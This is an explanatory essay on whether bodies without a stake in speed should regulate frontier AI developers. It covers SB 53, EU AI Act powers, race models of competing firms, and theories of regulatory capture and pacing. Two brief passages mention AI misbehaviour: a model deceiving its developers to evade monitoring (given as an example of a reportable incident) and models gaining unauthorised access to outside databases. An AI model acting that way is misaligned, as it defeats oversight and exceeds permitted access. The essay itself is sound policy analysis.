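# Government regulation of frontier AI by bodies with no stake in speed: the arguments for and against

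## What an outside regulator is and what it could be allowed to do

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and official powers that apply to the companies building the most capable AI systems. Much of the argument about it concerns who decides whether a new model is safe enough to release to the public. That decision is usually made by an executive of the company that built the model, who gains from approving it. Supporters of outside regulation want someone who gains nothing from approval to have a say, and perhaps to make the final decision. Opponents doubt that governments can find such a person, or that the person would know enough to decide well.

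### The main terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold, so they usually base it on the computing power used in training. California's SB 53, the first American state law of this kind, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

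Computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. The paper acknowledges a drawback of this definition, which is that somebody must assess the danger before anyone knows whether the rules apply. A computing threshold is easier to apply because a company can work out how much computing power it will use before training starts. But better algorithms get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to change the state's definition.

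A stake in speed is anything a decision-maker gains when AI arrives sooner. The obvious example is revenue, which goes to developers, their investors and their suppliers. Some of that money also reaches policy researchers. Brookings, a Washington think tank that has published firm calls for outside rules, discloses Google, Amazon and Meta as donors but says donations do not influence its authors.

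Careers can give people a stake even if they own no shares. A researcher's standing rises when their model is released, and an official may hope for a job at a company they regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, records several job moves in its contributor notes. One co-author has since gone to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI, while another co-author has joined the California office that receives the companies' incident reports. None of this proves bias, but not being employed by a developer is a weaker guarantee of independence than it sounds.

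Elected politicians want votes, which can give them a reason to favor faster AI progress or to accept slower progress. A boom wins votes for the politicians who presided over it, but according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, 80 percent of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows.

Governments, and above all their security services, have a stake in national advantage. According to PBS, President Trump called off the signing of an AI order in May 2026 because he disliked the text and did not want "anything that's going to get in the way" of the American lead over China. The order he signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to enhancing "our global AI dominance".

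An outside regulator is a body that has legal authority over developers and that developers do not own, fund or choose. This definition excludes the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models before release but lacks legal authority because it does so under voluntary agreements (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It also excludes the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning in September (Stan, 2026). That body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms police their own trade under federal supervision. In this arrangement, called a self-regulatory organisation, the industry funds the body that makes and enforces its rules.

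A regulator can still count as outside if the companies it regulates fund it, as long as they can't refuse or redirect the payment as they could an auditor's fee. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) raises the possibility of a US regulator that AI companies would have to fund by law.

A regulator outside the companies may still have a stake in speed. Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president, but he thinks Congress probably no longer has the constitutional power to make it so, because the Supreme Court has rejected independent agencies with few exceptions. A commission under presidential control would answer to someone who has to consider votes and national advantage. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled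 by the White House.

### The powers, from weakest to strongest

People who agree that there should be a regulator can still disagree about what powers it should have. The main options differ in how early the regulator learns of a problem and who makes the final decision.

The mildest power is to require developers to publish safety plans. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company sets its own thresholds for danger. The state can penalise a company for breaking its plan or making misleading statements about it, but it is hard to punish a company that honestly follows a weak plan.

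Regulators can learn what went wrong from incident reports. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will see only anonymised yearly summaries. The obvious weakness of incident reports is that the regulator receives them only after the event, and only if the company noticed it.

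A third-party audit substitutes an outside assessment for the company's own. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require one every year. An audit is worth little unless the auditors have expertise, time and deep access to the model, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that a shallow one gives false assurance. Who hires the auditors also matters. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) recalls that before the financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities while being paid by the banks selling them. Illinois developers will hire their own auditors, so even an honest Illinois auditor is not an outside regulator in the sense used here.

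In pre-release testing, officials or outside experts check a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, before the public can use it. The June order invites developers to give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer that gets an alarming result can still release the model unless the tester or another authority has the power to block the release.

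That power comes in two forms. The first is recall. Under *Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The second is licensing, as with new medicines, where nothing goes on sale until the regulator has agreed. A regulator that is short of staff lets dangerous models through under a recall regime, but holds up every model, including the harmless ones, under a licensing regime. Sunstein supports emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, but on licensing he writes only "This is not clear."

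Limits on development apply before a model is ready for release. A regulator could require a licence to train a model, make security measures compulsory, or cap how much more computing power each new model may use than the last. Anderljung and colleagues gave reasons for starting this early: thieves can steal a model that is still in the laboratory, and a company can use one internally without ever selling it. They also cited precedents in the United States, where an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before even a test flight, and laboratories holding the most dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

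Some current proposals go further and would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. Lorica complains that nobody has said what such a pause would prohibit, such as whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline.

### Rules on uses and rules on development

All these powers apply to the company that makes the model. A much older approach regulates what people do with a product. A hospital that uses AI to read scans answers to health regulators, and a bank that uses it to judge loans must follow lending law, no matter who built the system. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely, would rely on such laws by default. Google's Kent Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, proposes adapting existing laws for everyday applications and using an industry-backed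 standards body with voluntary audits for frontier models. The European Union regulates both model providers and uses of AI, on different timetables. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), enforcement against model providers was to begin in August 2026, while rules for certain high-risk uses were delayed until December 2027 or later.

The argument for rules on development is that rules on use only work on users whom regulators can find, and a hospital is easier to find than a criminal with a stolen model. If a model does something dangerous inside the laboratory, there is no user to regulate. The argument against is that restricting development affects every later use of the model, nearly all of which may be harmless or valuable. The choice therefore depends a good deal on where one expects the worst harm to start.

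### The argument and three objections

Written out as premises, the case for an outside regulator runs as follows.

1. A frontier model can do severe harm to people who had no say in its release.
2. The people who now decide on release have a stake in speed and would bear only part of that harm, so they will sometimes go ahead too early.
3. Concern for reputation does not correct this enough, and neither do voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law obliges a company to keep.
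4. A government can create a body with no stake in speed and keep it that way.
5. That body would know enough to tell dangerous models from safe ones, and its mistakes would cost less than the harm it prevents.
6. Its rules could keep up with the technology.

If all six hold, governments should give such a body authority over frontier developers. Even the leaders of some of these developers support parts of the case. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a plan that includes independent testing.

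One objection to premise 5, on competence and cost, is that governments will regulate badly. A regulator may be too ignorant to spot a dangerous model, or so cautious that it blocks things that would do more good than harm. When the European Union's powers over frontier models took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

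Regulatory capture is a different worry, and it casts doubt on premise 4, on independence. A captured regulator may be perfectly competent, but it has come to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

Others reject premise 6, objecting that lawmakers can't write or revise rules as fast as the technology changes. This is usually called the pacing problem. Tom Wheeler wants rules, but he grants in *Governing the AI Transition* (2026) that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. Ziosi calls the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed.

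The three objections are related. A regulator without experts has to borrow them from the industry, and Anderljung and colleagues named this shortage as a route to capture. The objections also weigh more heavily against some powers than others. Slowness and ignorance do little damage in an office that only collects incident reports, but a lot in one that must approve every release. Someone can therefore consistently accept the argument for audits and reject it for licences.

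The three objections also do not rebut the first half of the argument. Someone who rejects the basic case for outside regulation has to deny that the harms are likely or severe, as Lorica partly does, or hold that competition already makes companies careful. The second view is known as the race to the top, in which firms copy each other's safety practices to win staff, customers or reputation. The opposite is the race to the bottom, in which each firm becomes less careful because its rivals do.

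### Where the modern case began

The argument in roughly this form goes back to a 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, research institutes, a law firm and several AI companies. The paper starts from three problems: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and models spread. Meta's LLaMA was a recent example of the third problem. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the model's weights, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

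They concluded from this that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They wanted safety standards, ways for regulators to monitor development, and some means of enforcement, with licences only for the riskiest work. They also listed most of the objections that opponents still make, including regulatory capture and rules that are set too early and become hard to change, and added that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies.

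That last warning matters because some of the co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that this would raise suspicions of bias and called the suspicion "healthy". Company employees asking for regulation can be read as testimony against their own interest, or as large firms welcoming rules that small rivals could not afford.

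The paper is now dated because it described severe danger as something the next generation of models might pose. Ziosi can point to models that have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

By December 2026, the European Union could evaluate frontier models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). California's disclosure law was in force. Similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The US federal government still relied on voluntary arrangements. The June order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The joint commitment that the White House and leading companies released in the autumn is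 also voluntary (Londono, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

### What kinds of evidence there are

There are almost no cases yet of an outside regulator blocking a frontier model, so the evidence on the six premises is mostly indirect. The expert group on frontier AI set up by California's governor drew on empirical research, historical case studies and modelling, according to the California State Assembly. Experiments can also provide evidence.

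A formal model describes imaginary competitors mathematically. It can show that racing leads to too little care under stated assumptions, and which assumption the result depends on, but it cannot show that real companies fit those assumptions. Experiments put real people in a simplified race or inspection and change one thing at a time. This makes them good at isolating causes, but their subjects are often students playing for small sums.

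Case studies of older regulators, in fields such as aviation or medicine, involve real stakes and decades of results, and they bear most directly on whether regulators stay independent, competent and up to date. But writers can choose cases that suit their argument, and no one can know what would have happened without the regulator. Observing AI companies and AI lawmaking avoids the need for analogy, but it covers only a handful of firms over a few years. Those firms knew throughout that regulation might be coming, so the threat of it may partly explain their good behaviour.

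## Models of why competing developers take too little care

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves the whole cost of treating it and suffers only a little from the dirty water. The second premise of the case for outside regulation applies this reasoning to frontier AI. A developer that skips a month of testing keeps the whole advantage of an earlier release, but if the model then causes a disaster, most of the damage falls on other people. A company can therefore test too little even if everyone there is sensible and well informed.

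Competition adds another pressure, because even a developer that worried about the damage might think that slowing down would only let a less careful rival take the market.

### A race between two firms

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two pressures work together. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast firm beats a careful one 90 percent of the time. Each fast firm adds a 2 percent chance of a disaster in which each firm would lose 100 and the public would lose 10,000.

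If both firms are careful, each can expect 50. If only one is fast, it expects 90 from the prize minus 2 for the risk of disaster, or 88. Its careful rival expects 10 minus the same 2, or 8, because the disaster would hit both. If both are fast, the risk doubles and each expects 50 minus 4, or 46.

| One firm's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 | 8 |
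| Firm is fast | 88 | 46 |

A firm gains 38 by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore go fast and get 46 each, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The race leaves each firm only 4 worse off but the public an expected 400 worse off. Each firm that goes fast creates an expected loss of 204 and bears 2 of it.

A regulator can change the firms' choice by making each expect a penalty above 38 for going fast. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine must exceed 76. If it catches a tenth, the fine must exceed 380, nearly four times the prize. A firm is not deterred by the part of a fine it cannot pay, so heavier fines cannot always make up for weak inspection. Legal caps on fines, like the European Union's, also limit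 how far a regulator can raise them.

Opponents of regulation could object that this example leaves out the benefits of speed to everyone but the winner. Two fast firms create an expected loss of 408, including their own losses. If getting the technology sooner were worth more than 408 to patients and customers, the race would benefit society and a fine that stopped it would do harm. The example shows why firms ignore most of the risk they create, but not whether the risk is worth taking.

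### The number of competitors and what they know

Real developers can choose how careful to be, not just whether to be careful or fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

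A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n equal teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when each team's safety level, s, is µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

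For example, suppose µ is 2, so that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution, and enmity is at its maximum. Two teams will then take full precautions, but the chance of disaster is 33 percent with three teams and 60 percent with five. Halving the enmity between the five teams reduces that chance to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams and building trust between them would help. Merging is hard to reconcile with the worry that regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

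They also found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who fell behind also chose unsafe development more often. When capabilities are public, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, so it cuts safety if the second team is close behind.

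A law that made companies reveal their progress would not necessarily add to the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but harder if they learn that they are close.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of that paper, traces the 2013 result to the extreme assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. If luck also matters, cutting corners gives a team less of an advantage. Public information is then often safer than private information, and it is more dangerous only when a small lead nearly guarantees a win.

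The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race is more dangerous when losers can cause one too, partly because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take less care. Each team can also leave precautions to the others, as countries leave it to each other to cut carbon emissions.

### Firms that can slow down

In these models each team makes a single choice. Real developers watch each other and adjust, so they might hold back without any regulator. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would hold back on their own.

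Each firm in the model decides at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace below full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

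The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can follow a strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may get some distance ahead of safety research, but then it pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. If the two firms are level and slightly too far ahead of safety research, both pause until it catches up, then advance together at its pace. If they are much too far ahead, they keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting.

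A strategy lasts only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by abandoning it alone. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it falls as its rival's capability grows, and g the pace of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival continues at full speed.

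Of the two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster, expressed as a constant rate, is below the lower cutoff, and only pacing is when the risk is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research at half speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one of the paper's examples the risk is 0.9, so both firms would be better off pacing, but each races because it expects the other to. A leader that slows down until a determined racer catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

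Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but it may not eliminate the racing equilibrium. If risk starts at zero and grows steadily as a firm gets further ahead of safety research, there are always some levels of danger at which racing remains an equilibrium, even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm. The firm then pulls ahead very slowly, so it gains less by racing, but the danger that would deter it is also smaller. If risk instead jumped to a fixed level as soon as a firm got too far ahead, fast enough safety research would end the race.

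In this model, firms restrain themselves when the danger to their own profits is high enough, which might give opponents of regulation some support. The firms ignore all other harm, so the prospect of a disaster that killed many people but left both companies in business would not deter them. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also took society's losses into account.

Restraint also depends on whether each firm can see what the other is doing. Companies can keep their most capable models private, and the longer one can race in secret, the bigger its lead when its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay in detection makes pacing impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside a company, to shorten the delay. These evaluators could help without any power to block a model.

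Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can stop but not start again. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. But when firms only partly trust each other, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

### One firm's restraint against a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the difference between voluntary restraint and a binding rule. In the paper's model, three companies pass through the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power used to make models more capable would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

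If only one company adopts that limit, its rivals slow down a little and the risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from the common rule. Requiring every company to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety work from 5 to 25 percent, without limiting speed, would lower the risk only to 54 percent, because the companies would respond by racing faster.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the advantage of arriving early so that the model would reproduce the race. The model therefore assumes that companies race that hard and shows what follows. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, no value for the advantage of arriving early would produce the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher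 puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume such rapid progress.

The split between the two pressures is just as sensitive. Competition for the prize explains 65 percent of the extra risk from racing when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, but 44 percent when it is 25 percent, averaged over two ways of calculating the share. The rest comes from each company ignoring the harm it might do to the others. The calculation leaves out harm to the public.

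### A weak rule on the wrong firm

Even if competition leads to too little care, a rule can make things worse. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer can invest in safety first, then the specialist can, and they share the revenue.

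In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm pays the square of the safety it adds. If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to 0.49 and asks nothing of the developer. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must make up the whole 0.49 or sell nothing. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25, the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost zero, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

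The loss is tiny in this case, but by the same arithmetic a weaker minimum of 0.40 brings safety down to 0.40. If the minimum is much lower than that, the developer goes back to investing and the rule has no effect. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version of the model, some weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever each firm gets a share of the revenue.

Rules on both firms can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and both firms make more money than without regulation. Each firm was willing to invest more in exchange for the other doing the same, but neither could trust the other's promise until the law enforced it, which gives companies an honest reason to ask for regulation.

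The result weakens the case for regulating only the uses of AI, because the developer may leave safety to its customers. But it may depend on how Laufer and colleagues built their model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a different cost formula, adds competition between specialists, and finds no backfiring. In both models, unsafe products earn less or cost more to run, so safety is profitable. Neither model covers a catastrophe that harms people who are not customers.

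### Reputation, liability and the race to the top

Critics of the race models think the models leave out forces that make companies careful, such as reputation. In Tsoy's model, businesses that use an AI model lose money after accidents, through fines or lost reputation, so they invest in safety. Competition generally leads them to invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit. A frontier developer, which supplies the underlying AI model, may still invest too little because it cannot collect the full value of a safer model from its customers.

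Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, add that race models usually leave out users' trust and the effect of scandals. They also note that several AI companies may coexist, each with its own specialty, instead of one taking nearly everything. Both points suggest the pressure to race is weaker than it is in the models.

In the worked example, these forces would make firms careful only if customers disliked haste so much that a fast firm's chance of beating a careful one fell from 90 percent to below 52 percent. Customers would also have to recognise haste before the disaster. Han and colleagues suggest that the worst risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users, which would give firms another reason to take care. For this to be enough in the example, however, a firm's own expected loss would have to rise from 2 to more than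 40.

Liability addresses the externality more directly. If courts made each firm pay for all the harm it caused, going fast would add an expected 200 to its costs, far more than the 38 it gains. Regulators would not have to judge any model in advance. But a firm cannot pay more than it has, so in the example liability deters it from going fast only if it can pay more than 1,900 in damages, or 19 times the prize. Compulsory insurance could cover the gap, but the insurer would have to judge the risk in advance.

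The most optimistic reply is that competition can raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how this race to the top works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

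In the example, a careful firm would have to attract staff and customers worth more than 38 to it. Rivals would then copy its practices, and the fear of losing staff and customers would keep all the firms careful. This could work well for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can read a company's testing policy, but can't easily tell how thoroughly it runs the tests.

Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he admits that although a leading company has more influence over the others, it also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. He calls the race to the bottom "very real". In the same essay he proposes laws on testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development, so even he does not treat the race to the top as a substitute for regulation.

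### The regulator in these models

The models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Fudenberg and their co-authors contain no regulator. They can show that competing firms reach a worse outcome than they could by cooperating, but not that a real government would improve that outcome.

The other models that include a rule assume that an all-knowing enforcer applies it. Laufer and colleagues assume that the regulator can measure each firm's safety exactly, punishes every breach severely, and has no aims of its own. But their results suggest that a real regulator would need to know a lot about the firms' costs to tell a helpful minimum from a harmful one. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement. Gan chooses the common limit that is best for the companies, and assumes that whoever sets it knows how the risk changes with speed and can hold every company to it.

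The worked example is no more realistic, because it assumes a regulator that knows firms gain 38 by going fast, knows what share of violations it catches, and wants to stop violations. Suppose the regulator sets a fine of 80, believing that it catches half of violations and that the expected penalty is therefore 40. If it really catches a tenth, the expected penalty is 8 and both firms go fast. The regulator's motives matter as much as its knowledge. If inspection worked as planned, either firm would gain up to 30 by persuading the inspectors to catch it only a tenth of the time. If both firms persuaded them, each would end up with 38 instead of the 50 it would get under strict inspection.

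## Theories of why regulators fail

Economists and legal scholars have offered four main reasons why a real regulator might do worse than the ideal one in the race models. The industry may win the regulator over, the regulator may know too little, its rules may come too late, or its officials may fear blame so much that they block things they should allow. These failures lead to different mistakes, and fixing one can make another worse.

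### How an industry gains control

The modern theory of capture starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Many earlier economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes get it wrong.

George Stigler thought industries want four things from the state: money, protection from new competitors, action against substitute products, and help with fixing prices. Protection is often worth more than money, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would share it. When Stigler wrote in 1971, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Railways used regulation against trucks, which were a substitute for trains. In the early 1930s, Texas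 and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Olson (2008), in *collective action*, restated an explanation he had first published in 1965 for why voters put up with this even though they outnumber any industry. If two firms would gain equally from a favourable law, each gets half of whatever its own lobbying achieves. In a group of a million people, each gets a millionth, so nobody finds it worth the effort, even if the group as a whole has more at stake. Some large groups, such as trade unions, get round this by rewarding or penalising individual members. Frontier AI has a handful of developers with a great deal of money at stake, while the people a disaster might harm include nearly everyone. By Olson's reasoning, the developers will find it far easier to organise.

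Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model in which the industry gets only part of what it wants. In one version, a regulator seeking political support sets a price, p, to maximise that support, M(p, π), where π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises and grows as profit grows, so the regulator raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support from consumers as it would gain from producers. This price is below the one that maximises profit, because a small cut from the profit-maximising price costs the industry almost nothing but still pleases consumers. By analogy, an AI regulator of this kind would choose safety rules stricter than developers want and weaker than the public wants.

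But voters can only punish what they find out about. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulatory agency that reports to Congress about a monopoly. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, Congress does not, and the agency sometimes finds out. If the agency discovers that costs are low, it can prove this to Congress or pretend that it found nothing. It cannot invent evidence. A low-cost firm profits when Congress stays ignorant, so it is willing to reward the agency for silence.

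In the model, an interest group has more power when it wants information hidden than when it wants it revealed. Congress's best response is to reduce how much the firm can gain from the agency's silence, even though this also weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs.

The same problem could arise with dangerous AI models. If a government testing team found that a model could help build a weapon, it could report the finding or call the tests inconclusive. Outsiders would struggle to tell a dishonest "inconclusive" from an honest one. Giving a second team its own access to the model would make it harder to buy the first team's silence.

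Laffont and Tirole list several ways an industry can reward regulators without bribing them, including befriending them, not criticising their agency in public, and hiring them when they leave. De Chiara and Schwarz, in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a firm may prefer offering jobs to paying bribes. Hiring is public, so it shows every serving official how the firm treats friendly regulators. It also requires no explicit deal, so the usual anti-corruption measures are ineffective against it.

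This movement of staff between regulators and industry, known as the revolving door, also has advantages. The prospect of a good job later can attract able people to an agency that pays less than industry, and can encourage them to show their competence. An AI regulator might need that attraction because it would have to recruit from the same small pool as the developers. According to Chicago Booth, critics of the revolving door have relied largely on anecdotes, though researchers have begun to measure its effects.

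### Weaker rules and closed markets

Stigler mostly described industries that used regulation to keep rivals out. An industry can also capture a regulator to weaken its rules. Moss and Carpenter call this "corrosive" capture in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, and think it is now probably the more common kind in the United States, because so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment.

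Either kind of capture could happen in AI. Developers who wanted weaker rules might seek higher thresholds, later deadlines or auditors of their own choosing, while those who wanted to keep rivals out might welcome a strict licence that cost millions of dollars to obtain. A strict rule therefore doesn't prove that the regulator is independent, and anyone studying AI lobbying has to look at which rules companies support as well as which they oppose.

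Weaker rules make an AI regulator less useful for preventing disasters. Keeping rivals out would raise prices and concentrate power, but its effect on safety is less clear. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, five teams took more risks than three, so a regulator that protected a few large developers could conceivably make AI safer.

### What a regulator cannot know

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* made the classic argument that a government cannot gather the knowledge it would need to plan a whole economy. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and the people who have it cannot pass it all on to a planner. Prices solve part of the problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

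Engineers at an AI company have local knowledge that they may never have written down, such as which safeguards keep failing and which test results they distrust. An official without this knowledge may require a safeguard that the engineers have already abandoned. This is a good reason for regulators to set the level of safety that companies must reach and let the companies work out how.

Hayek's argument is weaker as a case for leaving safety to the market. Prices only carry information about things people pay for, and a developer does not have to buy the right to expose strangers to a small chance of disaster. Hayek also assumed that somebody has the relevant knowledge. Koonin (2026) notes in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, that frontier systems do things their builders don't fully understand. Where that is true, neither the company nor the regulator knows enough.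 Koonin wants public funding for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model has learned and how it will behave.

Regulators also tend to learn about a technology's harms too late. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Ziosi's "evidence dilemma" is much the same problem applied to AI policy.

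Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. His advice would therefore support stricter checks before a developer publishes weights than before it offers the same model as an online service. It would also support rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them.

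### Rules that arrive late

A regulator that knows what to do can still take too long to do it. This pacing problem is partly due to the speed of AI, but many critics also blame the way governments write rules. A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, respond to the important ones and be ready to defend the rule in court. The White House also reviews the costs and benefits of major rules. In 1992 the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that such requirements had "ossified" rule-making, because agencies spent so much effort preparing for legal challenges that they avoided writing new rules or revising old ones.

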